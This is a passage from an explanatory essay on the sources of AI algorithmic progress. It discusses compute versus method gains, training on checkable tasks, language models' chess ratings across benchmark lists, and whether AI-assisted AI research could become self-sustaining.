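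The estimates for AI differ so much partly because researchers usually can't measure efficiency directly. They work out how much improvement the extra training compute should have caused, then credit the rest to better methods. This calculation has become harder since 2024 because laboratories have published little about their training compute. Hippke's experiment, which ran old and new programs on the same computer, would be hard to repeat at this scale because researchers would have to retrain large models with old methods.

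The gap between small and large models shows that some methods help only with enough computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the methods and T is the training compute. If T is 100, improving A from 50 to 100 raises capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving A to 1,000 adds nothing more until T grows. Go programs had the opposite problem before 2006, when faster computers hardly helped because programmers lacked a method that could use them.

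If AI followed this formula, a slowdown in computing power would eventually slow software gains. But researchers may have developed methods for large models simply because they expected to have more computing power every year. If the supply were fixed, they might look for different improvements. Christiano made a similar suggestion about chess, that programmers could have improved programs for slow machines more if anyone had wanted it.

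Research on general-purpose AI also requires computing power, as it does for Stockfish. By one estimate, only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 was used for final training runs, and the other 90% was used for experiments and other training.

### Data and tasks with checkable answers

Self-play gives a game program unlimited practice games, each with an exact result. General-purpose models start with text written by people, and developers can't produce more of it through self-play. Beren Millidge, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better filtering of the text and large purchases of training examples. Developers may be able to gain from filtering only once. Cunningham and colleagues think developers can expand the data for later stages of training more easily than the initial text.

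Some of those later stages resemble self-play. When a computer can check the answer to a task, such as a mathematics problem or a program with tests, the model can try the task many times and learn from the attempts that succeed. *Beyond Accuracy* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason this way without people writing out the reasoning for it. Other companies now build such tasks for the laboratories. But someone still has to supply suitable problems, whereas a game program finds a suitable opponent by playing itself.

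Cunningham and colleagues use this difference to separate narrow from broad capabilities. They expect AI to improve fastest at software development, games, mathematics and other work that is easy to check. Progress there could be very fast while messier work improved slowly, because messier work lacks reliable results for the same methods to learn from.

There is some evidence for such a divide. A survey of more than 5,000 executives found that nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. But slow adoption could explain this result even if models had improved equally at everything. Benchmark scores can't easily show whether the divide exists, because most benchmarks use questions with answers that can be marked.

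Many real decisions also lack the complete information that players have in chess and Go. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) gives this as Google DeepMind's reason for testing models on poker and Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify liars. Individual moves in these games are harder to judge than in chess, but both games still have winners, so they are much easier to score than most jobs.

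Progress on checkable tasks might also help with other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system working only to improve benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples. That method could then help with tasks that have little data. Nobody has yet shown how much of the gain would carry over, but language models' chess results show how well general training works in a field where specialised programs already excel.

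### Language models playing chess

In August 2025, Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle launched Game Arena, where general-purpose models play each other. The models had to produce every move from text, without a chess engine or a program to check that moves were legal. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gives estimated human ratings of 1686 for the winner, OpenAI's o3, and 1395 for xAI's Grok 4. A program needs a rating of about 3000 to enter the main engine championship.

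These ratings depend heavily on how the tester sets the scale. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested o3 at low effort against an engine with adjustable strength and rated it at about 758, only slightly above an average player. Chessbenchllm rates o3 at 1334. o3's three ratings span more than 900 points, partly because the effort settings and rules differ.

Chessbenchllm calibrates its ratings against engines that have played thousands of games on Lichess, including several that imitate human players at particular skill levels. The table uses only this list, to avoid some of the confusion of comparing ratings across lists. It shows each model that set a record on the list after September 2023, in order of release date.

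| Released | Model | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, high effort | 1963 | 1813–2112 | 51 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |

The record stood for more than two years and then rose by 535 points in about three months. It has risen little since February 2026, although the margins of error are too large to rule out a further gain. General capability rose much more steadily over the same period, so a smooth trend on an index of many tests can hide sudden changes in a single skill.

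Chess strength also doesn't closely follow general capability. GPT-6 Astra led the capabilities index in September, but its chess rating is 1996. GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort is rated 1587, slightly below GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a much older model that doesn't reason before it moves. Google may have used more chess data in training than its rivals did, in which case the Gemini models' lead in chess would be partly due to specialised training.

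Gemini 4 Carbon's rating corresponds to roughly 2132 on the human FIDE scale, about the level of the best chess computers a hobbyist could buy in 1990. The list's creator expects language models to do worse against people, who are better than engines at finding and exploiting a player's regular mistakes. A separate list, described by Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*, ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first among 265 models in April with a rating of 1869. That is about 300 points below the model's best rating on chessbenchllm.

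The design of language models doesn't prevent them from playing chess much better. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a Llama model that was trained specifically on chess and reached an estimated rating of 2630, which is grandmaster level. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on chess, and it performed nearly as well as much larger reasoning models. These results suggest that general-purpose models are limited more by a lack of chess training than by their network design.

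Princeton's Queen model shows how much a specialised component can contribute. It combines a language model with a network from the chess engine Leela, and Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) gives its rating as 2697. The Leela network alone is rated 2987. Without that network, the language model lost all 32 of its games and is rated 514. Losing every game shows only that a player is weak, so the exact figure depends on the rating method.

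A general-purpose model with access to a computer could run Stockfish, which would be enough for most practical purposes. The chess tests measure how well the model plays unaided. They suggest that general training can produce a strong club player, but that expert play still requires specialised practice or a specialised tool. Both may be much harder to provide for work that has no equivalent of self-play or Stockfish.

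### AI systems doing AI research

People proposed most of the changes to Stockfish, and computers only tested them. AI laboratories now use their own models to write code, run experiments and suggest improvements, so better models could speed up the research that produces the next ones.

The laboratories' own figures suggest that this help has grown quickly. Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview said its staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When it compared models' and people's choices of what to do next in AI research, Mythos Preview beat people 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in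 six months.

None of these figures measures how much faster AI improves. People may overestimate how much a tool helps them, and more lines of code don't necessarily mean more progress. METR's survey of technical workers found smaller self-reported gains, of 1.4 to 2 times. Outside evidence also shows an increase, but a smaller one than the laboratories' figures do. Epoch AI examined the public code of OpenAI's programming tool Codex and found that contributors completed very demanding work on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

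Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain an acceleration without growth in other inputs. Their condition is

r × s × 6.5 > 1

Here r is the return to research effort, the ratio Epoch AI's researchers also estimated for Stockfish, and s is the proportional gain in research effort from one extra point on the capabilities index. The 6.5 comes from their comparison of training compute and index scores. At that value, 1% more algorithmic efficiency adds 0.065 points.

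They set r at 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. The condition then requires each index point to increase research effort by at least 15%. The index rose 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) to Claude Opus 4.8. If AI made researchers four times as productive over that range, the gain was about 9% per point.

With those numbers, a 1% improvement in efficiency leads to 0.56% more research effort, which supports a further 0.56% improvement. Each round is smaller than the last, so the feedback speeds up progress but can't keep it accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI hasn't reached self-sustaining acceleration, though they think the feedback is getting stronger.

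Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely enough to change the conclusion. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, and research effort still triples, r is 2.1 and each index point needs to add only about 7%, so the measured 9% would be enough. With Gundlach's 2.5-fold growth for the largest models, the requirement rises to 18%, and 9% would fall short.

Dividing one growth rate by another is also a risky way to estimate r. For Stockfish it gave 2.4, far above the fuller model's 0.825. The method also requires steady growth, which is implausible for laboratories whose use of AI is changing so quickly. With an r of 0.825, each index point would need to add about 19%.

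The 9% figure could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold productivity gain is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point. But 9% is an average over 16 points, and recent models probably helped more than earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the recent rate would be about 17%, just above their threshold. The available data only weakly support their judgement that acceleration isn't yet self-sustaining.

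Forecasts made before their paper also differ. In August 2025, METR asked experts and forecasters with strong records for the chance that growth in effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the forecasters. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. The two forecasts concern different events, since a system could build its successor without making progress three times as fast.

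Even a strong feedback loop could weaken if AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose that training a model has two stages of equal cost and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls to 55% of the original, so efficiency rises to only about 1.8 times its original level. Even making that stage free would only double efficiency, so AI would have to improve the other stage to achieve more.

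If AI proposes ten times as many ideas but the laboratory's computers can test only twice as many, most will have to wait. Epoch AI adds that even millions of automated researchers would have to divide their work and combine the results, which could limit how much they speed up progress. Nobody has measured how well extra AI researchers can substitute for experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could measure this by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each.
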